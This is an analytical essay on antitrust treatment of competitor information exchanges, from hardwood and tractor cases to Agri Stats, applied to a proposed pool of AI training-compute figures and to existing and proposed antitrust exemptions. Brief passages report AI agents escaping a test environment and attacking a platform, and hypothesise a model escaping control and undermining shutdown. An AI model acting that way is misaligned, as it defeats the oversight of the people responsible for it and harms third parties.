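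Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court moved some way towards the dissenters. The association's 22 member companies made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. The association calculated average costs, distributed a booklet of freight rates and circulated summaries of past sales, prices and stocks without naming the companies. The summaries also appeared in trade journals that most buyers read. In its brief, the U.S. government (1924) argued that neither filing copies of the plan with the Justice Department and the FTC nor charging reasonable prices was a defence.

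The Court allowed the exchange anyway, because the government had not proved that the members had agreed on prices or output, or that the exchange had restrained competition. Trade associations could openly collect and circulate figures on costs, production, stocks and past prices, as long as their members did not try to act together on those figures.

*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States*, decided on the same day, involved production and stock figures as well as information about individual customers. Builders often obtained a guaranteed price from several cement makers for the same job, then ordered more than the job needed if the market price rose. The makers shared details of these contracts to catch builders who did this. The Court accepted the sharing as protection against fraud and thought it natural that sellers of such a standard product charged similar prices.

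The flooring makers had about twice the market share of the hardwood producers, so market share cannot explain why only the flooring makers won. The Court was more concerned with the kind of data and what the members did with them. If a compute pool published past totals, its reports would resemble the flooring association's summaries. They would start to resemble Gadd's reports if the pool's staff commented that the industry was training too many large models.

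### Boxes, wallboard and salaries

Later courts paid more attention to market structure. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States asked each other for the latest price charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected to provide the same information in return. They had no central statistician and asked only occasionally. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, because they shipped about 90% of the region's boxes, the boxes were much alike, and customers bought mainly on price. A seller that knew a rival's exact price had a reason to match it rather than go much lower.

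The dissenters in *Container* had a reasonable case. Prices had been falling, and the number of box makers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years, which is unexpected if collusion is effective. The majority thought the exchange had kept prices from falling further.

*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) was a criminal case about wallboard makers who had phoned competitors to check the prices those competitors were offering. The Supreme Court held that exchanging prices is not illegal per se and can even make a market more competitive. The Court said judges should consider above all the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Current prices carry the most risk, though the Court did not list what companies could safely share.

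*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) comes closest to such a list. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued 14 oil companies that she said employed 80 to 90% of the industry's managers, professionals and technical staff. The companies exchanged detailed salary figures and budgets through a consultant, and their representatives met to discuss this information. A federal appeals court in New York let her case go ahead without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

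In the opinion, Sotomayor asks whether a few companies dominate the market and sell, or in this case buy, much the same thing. She then considers how recent and specific the information is, whether the public can see it, and whether the companies meet to discuss it. A court has to weigh all of these together, because current, company-level figures may do little harm among hundreds of small firms, while six firms may be able to work out each other's plans from fairly vague ones.

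Companies can get into trouble under competition law for sharing data about their inputs, such as salaries, as well as their prices. An AI developer could therefore face scrutiny for sharing data about its training compute, even though it sells access to models and not the compute itself.

### The American safe harbour and its withdrawal

For thirty years, companies could rely on something more precise than these cases. In 1993 the Justice Department and the FTC issued policy statements on health care, which they revised in 1996. One of the statements created a safe harbour for surveys of prices and wages, in which the agencies promised not to challenge an exchange except in extraordinary circumstances. It had four conditions:

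1. An outside party managed the survey. This could be a consultant, a university, a government agency or a trade association.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five companies contributed to each statistic.
4. No company accounted for more than 25% of any statistic, by weight, and the results were aggregated enough to hide each company's figures.

The safe harbour formally covered only hospitals and other health-care providers, and it did not mention production volumes. Lawyers in other industries nevertheless used it as a template. It never bound the courts, and private plaintiffs could still sue, but it gave companies a good idea of what the agencies would not challenge.

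Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior official at the Justice Department, had argued that the old conditions had become too lenient because algorithms can extract useful information from data that are several months old or that combine several companies' figures. This criticism applies especially to compute statistics, because the recipients would be among the companies best able to analyse them.

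In December 2024, the agencies next withdrew the broader *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) without replacing them, saying they no longer gave reliable guidance for modern markets. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the guidelines covered information sharing along with many other forms of cooperation and had their own safety zones.

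On 23 February 2026 the FTC and DOJ opened a public inquiry into new guidance. The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, such as algorithmic pricing or information and data sharing. Comments were due by 24 April, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026), a paper from the think tank American Action Forum, supports new guidance but warns that overly prescriptive rules could discourage useful cooperation. WilmerHale was still awaiting the new guidelines on 12 May.

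The withdrawals left companies without a promise that a careful exchange would go unchallenged. They did not make any exchange illegal, because the agencies cannot change the Sherman Act or the court decisions that interpret it.

### Agri Stats

The Agri Stats case is the best recent evidence of what the agencies will accept. Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, collected data directly from the accounting systems of America's largest chicken, pork and turkey processors. It audited the figures, converted them to a common basis and sold the processors reports on each other's prices, costs and output. Weekly reports used data from the previous week, and monthly reports used data 30 to 60 days old.

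The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states joined. Their complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that the company only "loosely anonymized" the figures, gave processors lists of the companies and plants that took part, and required each processor to submit complete data to get any reports. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets and restaurants. Its consultants also advised competing processors on how to use the data. An executive at Smithfield, a pork company, summed up their advice as "Just raise your price."

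The allegation most relevant to AI compute is about output. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to increase production because information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else was planning to. He did not need a promise from his rivals to hold back production, and an AI developer that could see its rivals' planned training runs would not need one either.

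According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), such an exchange can do harm even without a cartel, because a company that expects its competitors to notice and match a price cut has less reason to make one. The department considers an exchange riskier when the figures reveal strategic choices such as prices or output, when they are detailed, recent and reliable, and when only one side of the market can see them. Averages and anonymous figures can still be harmful.

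A regulator would want the administrator of a compute pool to audit the figures and convert them to a common basis, as Agri Stats did. The same work would make the figures more useful to rivals if the administrator sent them back, so reliability is an awkward test for such a pool.

The Justice Department's economist, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low as to cut one it showed to be high. He would have expected the two to be about equally likely in a competitive market. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019, after private buyers sued. Rysman estimated that, after accounting for other influences, pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began to report on bacon and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped.

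These estimates come from one side's expert, and no trial tested them. The pandemic disrupted the meat industry soon after the pork and turkey reports stopped, and the processors were also facing lawsuits, which could have made them more cautious about raising prices. The bacon result is harder to attribute to other causes, because prices moved in the expected direction both when the reports began and when they ended. But the estimates do not separate the effect of the production data from that of the price data.

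Agri Stats argued that there was no evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking. The judge refused to decide the case in its favour without a trial. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) quotes Agri Stats' president, Eric Scholer, as saying that the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs.

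The two sides settled in May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to start. *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reported in September that the court had given final approval. Turkey buyers separately obtained settlements of about $90 million from six producers and Agri Stats, according to *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals* (Wood, 2026).

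Under the judgment, Agri Stats must stop its sales reports but may still report on output and costs. It can publish only industry or quartile averages, with few exceptions, and may not rank companies or reveal who took part. The limits are looser in some respects than the old safe harbour and stricter in others.

| Feature | Health-care safe harbour, withdrawn in 2023 | Agri Stats judgment, 2026 |
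|---|---|---|
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average; at least 90 days after a production decision |
| Contributors to a statistic | At least five | At least three |
| Largest contributor's share | 25% | 70% |
| Access for customers | Not required | Required for most reports |
| Outside supervision | None | Monitor for seven years |

The right-hand column's limits on contributors and shares apply to statistics that cover at least half the sales of a type of meat. Agri Stats' subsidiary, Express Markets, already sold less detailed price reports to anyone and may continue to do so. If it adds a new product category, at least five processors must contribute and none may account for more than half the sales.

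The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the settlement terms "a slap on the wrist" for a deeply entrenched cartel. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the exchange was illegal. The judgment binds only Agri Stats, so a pool that followed the same terms could cite it as a useful precedent but would have no safe harbour.

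Its time limits would also work badly for AI. A chicken is usually ready for slaughter at about seven weeks, so a decision to raise a flock has mostly been carried out after 90 days. A 10^27 FLOP training run on the example cluster of 100,000 chips would still have 241 days left at that point. The Justice Department acknowledges that data several months old can still be current, for example when companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year. For compute, it would make more sense to count from the end of a training run, or from the model's release, than from the decision to start.

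### How tractor registrations became a monitoring tool

In the leading European case, the data came from government registration forms. Anyone who wanted to drive a new tractor on public roads in the United Kingdom had to register it with the Department of Transport on form V55. The form recorded the tractor's make, model and serial number, the dealer who sold it and the buyer's postcode.

The Department agreed to pass this information to the manufacturers' trade association, the Agricultural Engineers Association, for analysis of the industry. A computer company, SIL, processed the forms. Dealers also sent SIL copies of the form for tractors that didn't need to be registered, so the database covered almost everything the members sold.

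By 1975 at the latest, SIL was using the data to tell manufacturers how much their competitors sold. According to the European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992), each member could see every other member's sales and market share by model, engine power and area, down to small groups of postcodes. Some national figures were available daily. The eight participating companies made about 88% of sales in a market of some 20,000 tractors a year, and the four largest had nearly 80% between them.

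The Commission found no document in which the Department of Transport had agreed to this use. In an internal note of 1979, the association itself doubted that the Department would give the information to a group of individual companies without a trade association to represent broader interests. The data's official purpose was to register vehicles and then to analyse the industry as a whole. The manufacturers used the same forms to build a detailed record of each other's sales without having to submit a separate return.

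The members of the exchange knew which data were sensitive. At a meeting in November 1979, they agreed that yearly or quarterly totals by engine power were harmless if they covered the whole country or a large region. They classified figures that identified a manufacturer or model as confidential, and shared them only with companies that gave theirs in return. The association told the National Farmers' Union, which represented many of the buyers, that it couldn't release detailed figures without every participant's consent. In 1983 the chairman of the exchange described the arrangement as "a collection of swapping decisions".

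A manufacturer that gained sales in a district by cutting its prices could expect its rivals to notice almost at once. The members could also see when outsiders were gaining sales and defend themselves, and the outsiders' combined share hardly changed while the exchange existed. Other reports showed which dealers were selling outside their territories. The Commission had discovered the exchange in 1984 while investigating complaints that manufacturers were obstructing parallel imports, which are tractors that independent traders buy in one country and resell in another.

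The manufacturers notified the exchange to the Commission in 1988 and asked for its approval. They suspended it later that year and proposed a revised version in 1990. In 1992 the Commission prohibited both versions as far as they identified individual competitors' sales, but imposed no fine. It had no objection in principle to industry totals, even weekly ones, but it objected to totals that covered fewer than ten tractors in a given area, product group or period, because a company could often work out who had sold them.

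John Deere appealed, citing an economist's study which concluded that the exchange had helped competition and arguing that the Commission had not shown any actual harm. In *John Deere Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld the decision and held that the exchange's potential effects were enough. The main suppliers in a highly concentrated market could not lawfully share business secrets systematically and at short intervals for their sole benefit, because this removed uncertainty about how each would behave.

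In 1994, the lower court had added the qualification that more transparency is likely to increase competition in a market with many small sellers, because no seller can watch all the others or expect them to respond to its own decisions. AI developers would find it hard to rely on this because there are only a few large ones.

### Future plans in European law

The tractor exchange was illegal because of its likely effects. An exchange about future conduct can be a restriction "by object", which requires no analysis of effects. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the five Dutch mobile operators with their own networks had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers for signing up customers. The Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough if it removed uncertainty about when and how much competitors would change their conduct. The information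 did not have to concern consumer prices. The court also presumed that companies that stay in the market use what they have heard, unless they prove otherwise.

In *Banco BPN* (2024), the Court of Justice applied this approach to 14 Portuguese banks that had regularly exchanged information for more than ten years. The banks told each other their current and future credit spreads (the margins they add to a reference interest rate) and how much each had lent in the previous month. The Court held that, even without proof of a wider cartel, the exchange could be a restriction by object on a concentrated market, provided at least that the information about future spreads revealed the banks' intentions.

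That condition matters for production statistics because the monthly lending volumes were the banks' equivalent of output figures, and the judgment suggests that exchanging these alone might not have been a restriction by object. An authority would then have to examine the effects of the exchange, as the Commission did with tractors. A pool of past compute figures would probably need the same analysis. If the pool included planned runs, an authority might condemn it without examining its effects.

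The Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, revised in 2023, reflect these cases. They list exchanges of current and future production capacity as an example of a restriction by object. Data on the size of each developer's clusters could fall within this category even if no developer revealed any planned training runs. The guidelines also recommend considering how detailed and recent the information is, how often companies share it and whether customers can get it just as easily. They don't set an age at which data become harmless, because this depends on how quickly a market changes.

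The guidelines do not bind the courts and contain no numerical safe harbour like the former American one, but European companies at least have a current official text to consult.

### Four ways to release compute figures

If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum began sending it their training-run statistics, the legal risk would depend mainly on which figures the Forum released and to whom.

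A list of planned runs with the developers' names would be hard to defend. European authorities could treat it as a restriction by object, since it would tell each member what its competitors intended to do and when. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason if the developers had agreed only to share the list. But it would find that a small group of companies was exchanging detailed plans they could still change, and that few of the benefits depended on naming the developers. Gadd's questions about the next two months' production were part of the evidence that led the court to condemn the hardwood plan.

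Named figures for past runs would need closer scrutiny because their risk depends partly on their age. If a report showed that a developer had finished a large run last month, rivals could tell that a new model was coming, much as tractor makers could see a competitor's sales before those sales had time to develop. The same report would reveal much less a year after the model went on sale. Making the report public would also reduce the risk, but the Danish concrete case suggests that it would not remove it entirely. The Agri Stats judgment would forbid most company-level figures of this kind even after the required delay.

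An industry total is the easiest figure to release to members. The Supreme Court allowed similar summaries in *Maple Flooring*, and the Commission accepted them for tractors. With only six contributors, though, a total can reveal a lot. If one developer had 40% of the compute and another had 30%, the second could subtract its own figure from the total, as UMC could with the SICAS foundry total, and the first would account for 57% of the remainder. This total would satisfy the 70% limit in the Agri Stats judgment but not the old American limit of 25%.

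Breaking the total down would increase the risk. A quarterly figure for new runs above 10^26 FLOP might cover only two or three runs, far below the ten sales that the Commission required for tractors. An annual total for all training would hide individual runs better but show less about recent trends. Members would also have to avoid explaining their own part of the total at meetings, since this would undo the aggregation.

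Reports that only a regulator sees are the safest because they give competitors no information about each other. The developers would still have to agree on a common form and on how to count compute, but that agreement would hardly restrict competition if it left each developer free to train what it liked. The analysis could change depending on what the regulator then does with the reports. The tractor makers' data also began as reports to a government department and became a problem only after a trade association obtained them and passed the details to its members.

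## When does government involvement make such an exchange lawful?

Reports that only a regulator sees carry little legal risk, but pool members may also want to see some of the results, and officials may not object. Official approval protects companies only if it takes a form that a statute or the courts recognise. In the mid-1930s, major American oil companies jointly bought surplus petrol that was pushing prices down. They argued that federal officials had known about the buying and tacitly approved it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said this would not have given them immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for approving such plans and the companies had not followed it.

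Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. But Congress and the courts developed these routes for other purposes, and few of them fit a compute pool well.

### Petitions and reports to government

American companies may lobby together for laws that would harm their competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), a group of railways had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even if the campaigners want less competition. In *Pennington* (1965), it extended this protection to lobbying executive officials.

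The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could therefore jointly ask Congress for a reporting law and support their request with an estimate of their combined compute. Reports that a law already requires, such as notices under the EU's AI Act, are even less of a problem, because a developer that sends one is not making an agreement with its rivals.

The protection covers the petition, but not restrictions that companies themselves place on competition while pursuing it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city raised the fees, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal. The railways had asked the government to restrict competition, whereas the lawyers had restricted it themselves to put pressure on the government. If developers saw each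 other's plans for training runs while preparing a joint submission, the harm would likewise come from their own exchange. Sending copies of their reports to the Justice Department did not protect the hardwood producers in the 1921 case.

An industry standard remains private action even if legislators tend to adopt it. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. Many states routinely copied the association's code into law. The Court still refused antitrust immunity, because the decision was made by people with a financial interest in it. An industry body that wrote the standard for counting compute would face the same risk if its members used it to disadvantage a rival.

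### State supervision of private decisions

A state can replace competition with regulation if it takes responsibility for the result. The Supreme Court established this in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme that required raisin growers to hand over about 70% of their crop to pools that controlled its sale. Growers had proposed the programme, but a state commission had to approve it. The Court held that the Sherman Act restrains private companies and not the states, but warned that a state cannot simply authorise companies to break the Act.

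*Midcal* (1980) turned that warning into a two-part test. The state must clearly express a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise how private parties carry it out. California failed the second part because it made wine producers file their resale prices and punished wholesalers who charged less, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable.

The supervision must actually take place. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), title insurers set joint rates that took effect unless a state objected, and in some states officials had at most checked the arithmetic. The Supreme Court held that the power to object was not enough if officials did not use it.

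In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the test to an official body. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and the board had sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates needs active supervision, even if the state calls it a public agency. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the market.

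No current state law would protect a two-way compute pool. California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose safety information, but none has a policy of letting developers coordinate. A state that wanted to protect a pool would have to authorise the exchange by law and have officials examine what the pool released. It would also need staff who understood how a rival might use the figures. The Texas Railroad Commission had an easier case for immunity because its own commissioners set the oil quotas. Directors appointed by the developers would be in much the same position as the dentists on North Carolina's dental board. Federal agency approval would not help, because state-action immunity protects only state policies.

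### What a FINRA for AI would lack

Stockbrokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the 1930s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that most American brokers must join. Congress gave the exchanges and FINRA no general exemption from competition law, but courts have inferred immunity where that law would conflict with the SEC's work.

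In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker and refused to explain why. The SEC had no power to review the order, so the Supreme Court let the broker sue. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court rejected a suit over fixed commissions, even though they were an obvious form of price-fixing. The SEC had the power to approve or change those rates and had studied them for years, so a court that banned them would have been overruling the regulator.

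In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten banks of colluding to inflate the price of newly issued shares. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the practices were central to securities regulation, the SEC had authority over such sales and was using it, and a jury might draw the line between legal and illegal conduct differently from the SEC. This immunity from antitrust law can therefore cover conduct that the regulator forbids, which leaves customers to rely on the regulator alone.

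FINRA also runs a data pool. Dealers must report their corporate bond trades to its TRACE system, and FINRA publishes the prices. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules on what dealers report and what FINRA publishes.

An AI body with the same structure would have no such statute and no supervising agency. Courts infer immunity from a conflict between two acts of Congress, and no act puts a federal agency in charge of an AI industry body. Having officials attend its meetings would not change this. The body also could not force developers to join, so its largest member could leave, as Intel left WSTS. If Congress did create such a body, it would have to give an agency real control over it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it is probably unconstitutional for a private body to use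 that power without review.

### Agreements with officials in the room

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is the strongest existing protection that could apply to a two-way pool. It gives companies a defence if they follow a "voluntary agreement" that the government has organised. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes much of the procedure, which runs as follows:

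1. The President, or a senior official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or preparations for it.
2. The official gets the Attorney General's permission to consult the companies.
3. The government announces meetings to draft the agreement, and a federal official chairs them. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and the government keeps a full transcript. The public may attend unless national defence or confidentiality requires otherwise.
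4. The Attorney General consults the chair of the FTC and decides whether the agreement is necessary for a defence purpose that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve.
5. The government normally publishes the agreement, which then lasts for up to five years unless it is renewed.
6. The companies carry it out under official monitoring, and the Attorney General reports on its effects to Congress and the President every year.

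A company loses the defence if it departs from the agreement or acts in order to break competition law. Mondaq found no published court decision on how far the defence reaches, and no report of an Attorney General rejecting a proposal. President Trump has used section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear energy. The munitions agreement lets competing manufacturers share supply-chain information.

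An agreement of this kind could cover compute figures, including planned training runs, if the President decided that AI threatened national defence. The fourth step would be the main obstacle. If the government only wants to know what developers are training, each can report to it directly, which restricts competition less than sharing the figures with rivals. The Attorney General could more easily justify a two-way exchange that served a purpose direct reports could not, such as moving computing capacity between companies in an emergency. Developers also need an interested administration, because they cannot start the process themselves. The current one has dismissed a broader exemption for AI companies as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

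The oil industry has used a similar procedure since the 1970s. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil in a crisis. They needed the oil companies' help because the companies knew where the cargoes were. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave American companies an antitrust defence for helping the IEA under a voluntary agreement, which the Attorney General had to approve after consulting the FTC. The government announces meetings between the companies and the IEA in advance, officials can attend, and a record is kept. In a crisis, companies can send supply data to the IEA and help it find cargoes for countries that are short of oil.

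The IEA needed data on individual companies, mostly in emergencies, to get more oil to places that were running out. An industry total would not have shown which tankers could change course. A permanent quarterly pool of training figures would not relieve any shortage, and it would give developers many more chances to learn about each other.

### Research ventures, cyber threats and advance letters

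The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers weaker protection with much less supervision. It covers joint ventures in research and production, whose members can notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. A court must then judge the venture under the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of the triple damages usual in American competition law.

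The Act's definition of a joint venture includes the collection, exchange and analysis of "research or production information", which seems to describe a compute pool. But it excludes exchanges about costs, sales or prices that the venture does not reasonably need. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a statistical exchange even without the Act, so the main benefit would be the limit on damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise concludes that existing safe harbours, including this Act, would only partly protect companies that agreed to slow AI development. The Act is better suited to work on a common counting standard. It offers similar protection to standards organisations, though not to the companies that take part in them.

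Cybersecurity has a more generous rule because technical details about threats, such as the signature of a malicious program, reveal little about a company's prices or output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of this information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then made such sharing lawful. The Act does not protect exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

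This would cover part of what developers learn from a security incident. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could tell its rivals how the agents got out and which weaknesses they exploited. The amount of compute used to train the models would not normally count as information about a cyber threat, and details of OpenAI's next training run would be plans for future competition.

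The 2015 Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026, when its current extension ends, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states publicly whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan they have not yet carried out. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, that it had no objection to a programme for sharing information about physical and cyber security. The programme's rules barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

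The Frontier Model Forum could use the same procedure for a compute pool. It would probably get a favourable answer for a one-way pool, and might get one for old, industry-wide totals. A state or a private plaintiff could still sue despite a letter, and the department could change its mind, but developers would know more than they do now. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination under existing law.

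### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to give AI developers their own exemption from competition law. An article in Just Security argues for one, claiming that fear of competition law keeps American developers from working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly already share some information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

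The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies when they exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk, but only if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned limit.

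The risks covered by the bill include AI that substantially helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, disrupts critical infrastructure, or weakens people's ability to monitor or shut it down. AI that improves itself also counts if this creates a substantial risk of one of the other harms. The bill also covers theft, unauthorised access, and dangerous AI development by hostile states, including development in secret.

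Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk, though an "insubstantial part" of the activity could serve other purposes. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The exemption for information sharing would not permit price-fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

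| | Section 708 | Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval | Attorney General | None | None; notice to the Justice Department before a joint limit |
| Publicity | Agreement normally published | No publication required | Notices exempt from public disclosure |
| Information excluded | Anything outside the agreement | Prices, costs, customer lists, future competitive plans | Prices and costs |

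The bill does not mention compute, but figures about a single dangerous training run would probably qualify. For example, a developer that found a model improving itself and escaping control could warn its rivals and tell them how much compute had produced the behaviour. Estimates of a secret training run in China would probably qualify too.

A regular pool of every developer's compute figures would be much harder to justify on these grounds. Its members would have to show that the exchange did almost nothing to serve their business planning, even though most of the figures would concern ordinary training runs. A court might also treat compute figures as cost information. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days use 216 million chip-hours, so a rival that assumed a cost of $2 per chip-hour would estimate the bill at $432 million.

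However, the bill drops the 2015 Act's exclusions for customer lists and for plans about future competition, both relevant here. A developer could therefore argue that the exemption covers sharing information about its planned training runs for a security purpose.

Companies would have a stronger argument if they had notified the Justice Department of a joint limit on training. They could hardly keep to such a limit without checking each other's compute, so a court might treat the exchange as part of the protected coordination. The bill's exclusion for cost information applies to its information-sharing provisions, not to joint limits. The bill could therefore give more protection to an exchange used to enforce a training limit than to one that only produced statistics.

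The Justice Department could not approve or reject a joint limit in advance, and the bill sets no waiting period. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies afterwards if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes notice as mandatory before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, so companies could start exchanging information without telling anyone.

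Representative Bob Latta offered similar text as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. His version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would send notices to the FTC as well. It would also remove the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This would give the agencies more control than the Senate bill would, but leave companies less certain that an exchange was safe.

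The exemption had not become law by early December 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The Senate then failed to open debate on its defence bill in a 50 to 46 procedural vote in July, according to MeriTalk. By early December the bill was in final negotiations, and party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. If negotiators leave the exemption out and Congress does not pass it separately, Banks and Schiff will have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress in January.

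### Conduct that a European state compels

European competition law excuses companies only when the state leaves them no choice, so encouragement from officials is not enough. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the EU Court of Justice held that competition rules apply to what companies do on their own initiative. Companies are not responsible if a national law requires the conduct or removes any room for competition.

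Even a legal obligation may not protect companies for long. Italian law once required the country's match manufacturers to belong to a consortium that divided production among them. In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), the EU Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must set aside a law that makes companies break EU competition rules. The authority cannot punish the companies for what the law had forced them to do, but it can punish them if they continue after its decision. The manufacturers could also be liable for restricting competition more than the law required, for instance in how they shared out the quotas.

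The AI Act requires developers to send their compute estimates to the Commission, but not to each other. A developer that passed its notice to a rival would be acting on its own initiative, even if the Commission already had the same figures.

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe either. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1988), American exporters pointed out that a US statute exempted their export association from American competition law. The Court of Justice saw no conflict with European law, because the statute allowed the exporters to cooperate but did not require it. The Banks–Schiff bill would also allow cooperation without requiring it, so developers that relied on it to exchange training plans could still face a European investigation if the exchange affected competition in the EU.

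## How could a pool inform regulators without informing rivals?

No current exemption clearly protects AI developers that show each other their training plans, so a pool must be designed to keep each developer's plans from its rivals. A regulator needs each developer's figures in enough detail to check them, while rivals should learn as little as possible. Statistics offices have long faced the same problem with business surveys, and most of their methods would also work for compute. The main difficulty is that a compute pool would have only a handful of contributors.

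### What should developers count?

An administrator can add up figures from different developers only if they all count the same work. The developers even need a shared definition of an operation. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations to match the way chipmakers usually state speed. A developer that counted it as one would halve its reported total.

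The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broad rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute for pre-training and for generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model) that the developer keeps to itself. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments that only taught their researchers something, and recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory.

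Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model attempts many tasks, and training then strengthens the behavior that scored well. The guidelines' annex on counting compute doesn't mention it by name. The updates to the model clearly count, because they change its parameters. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the natural reading is that they count too, including those that scored poorly. But a developer that read the annex differently could leave out a lot of compute, since generating the attempts often takes more compute than the updates.

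The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also excludes recomputation and any model version the developer discards. It does not address reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Suppose a developer's chips perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations on one project, divided as follows.

| Work | Operations (10^25) | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 18 | Counted | Counted |
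| Reinforcement learning | 6 | Counted, on the natural reading | Not addressed |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 3 | Counted | Not addressed |
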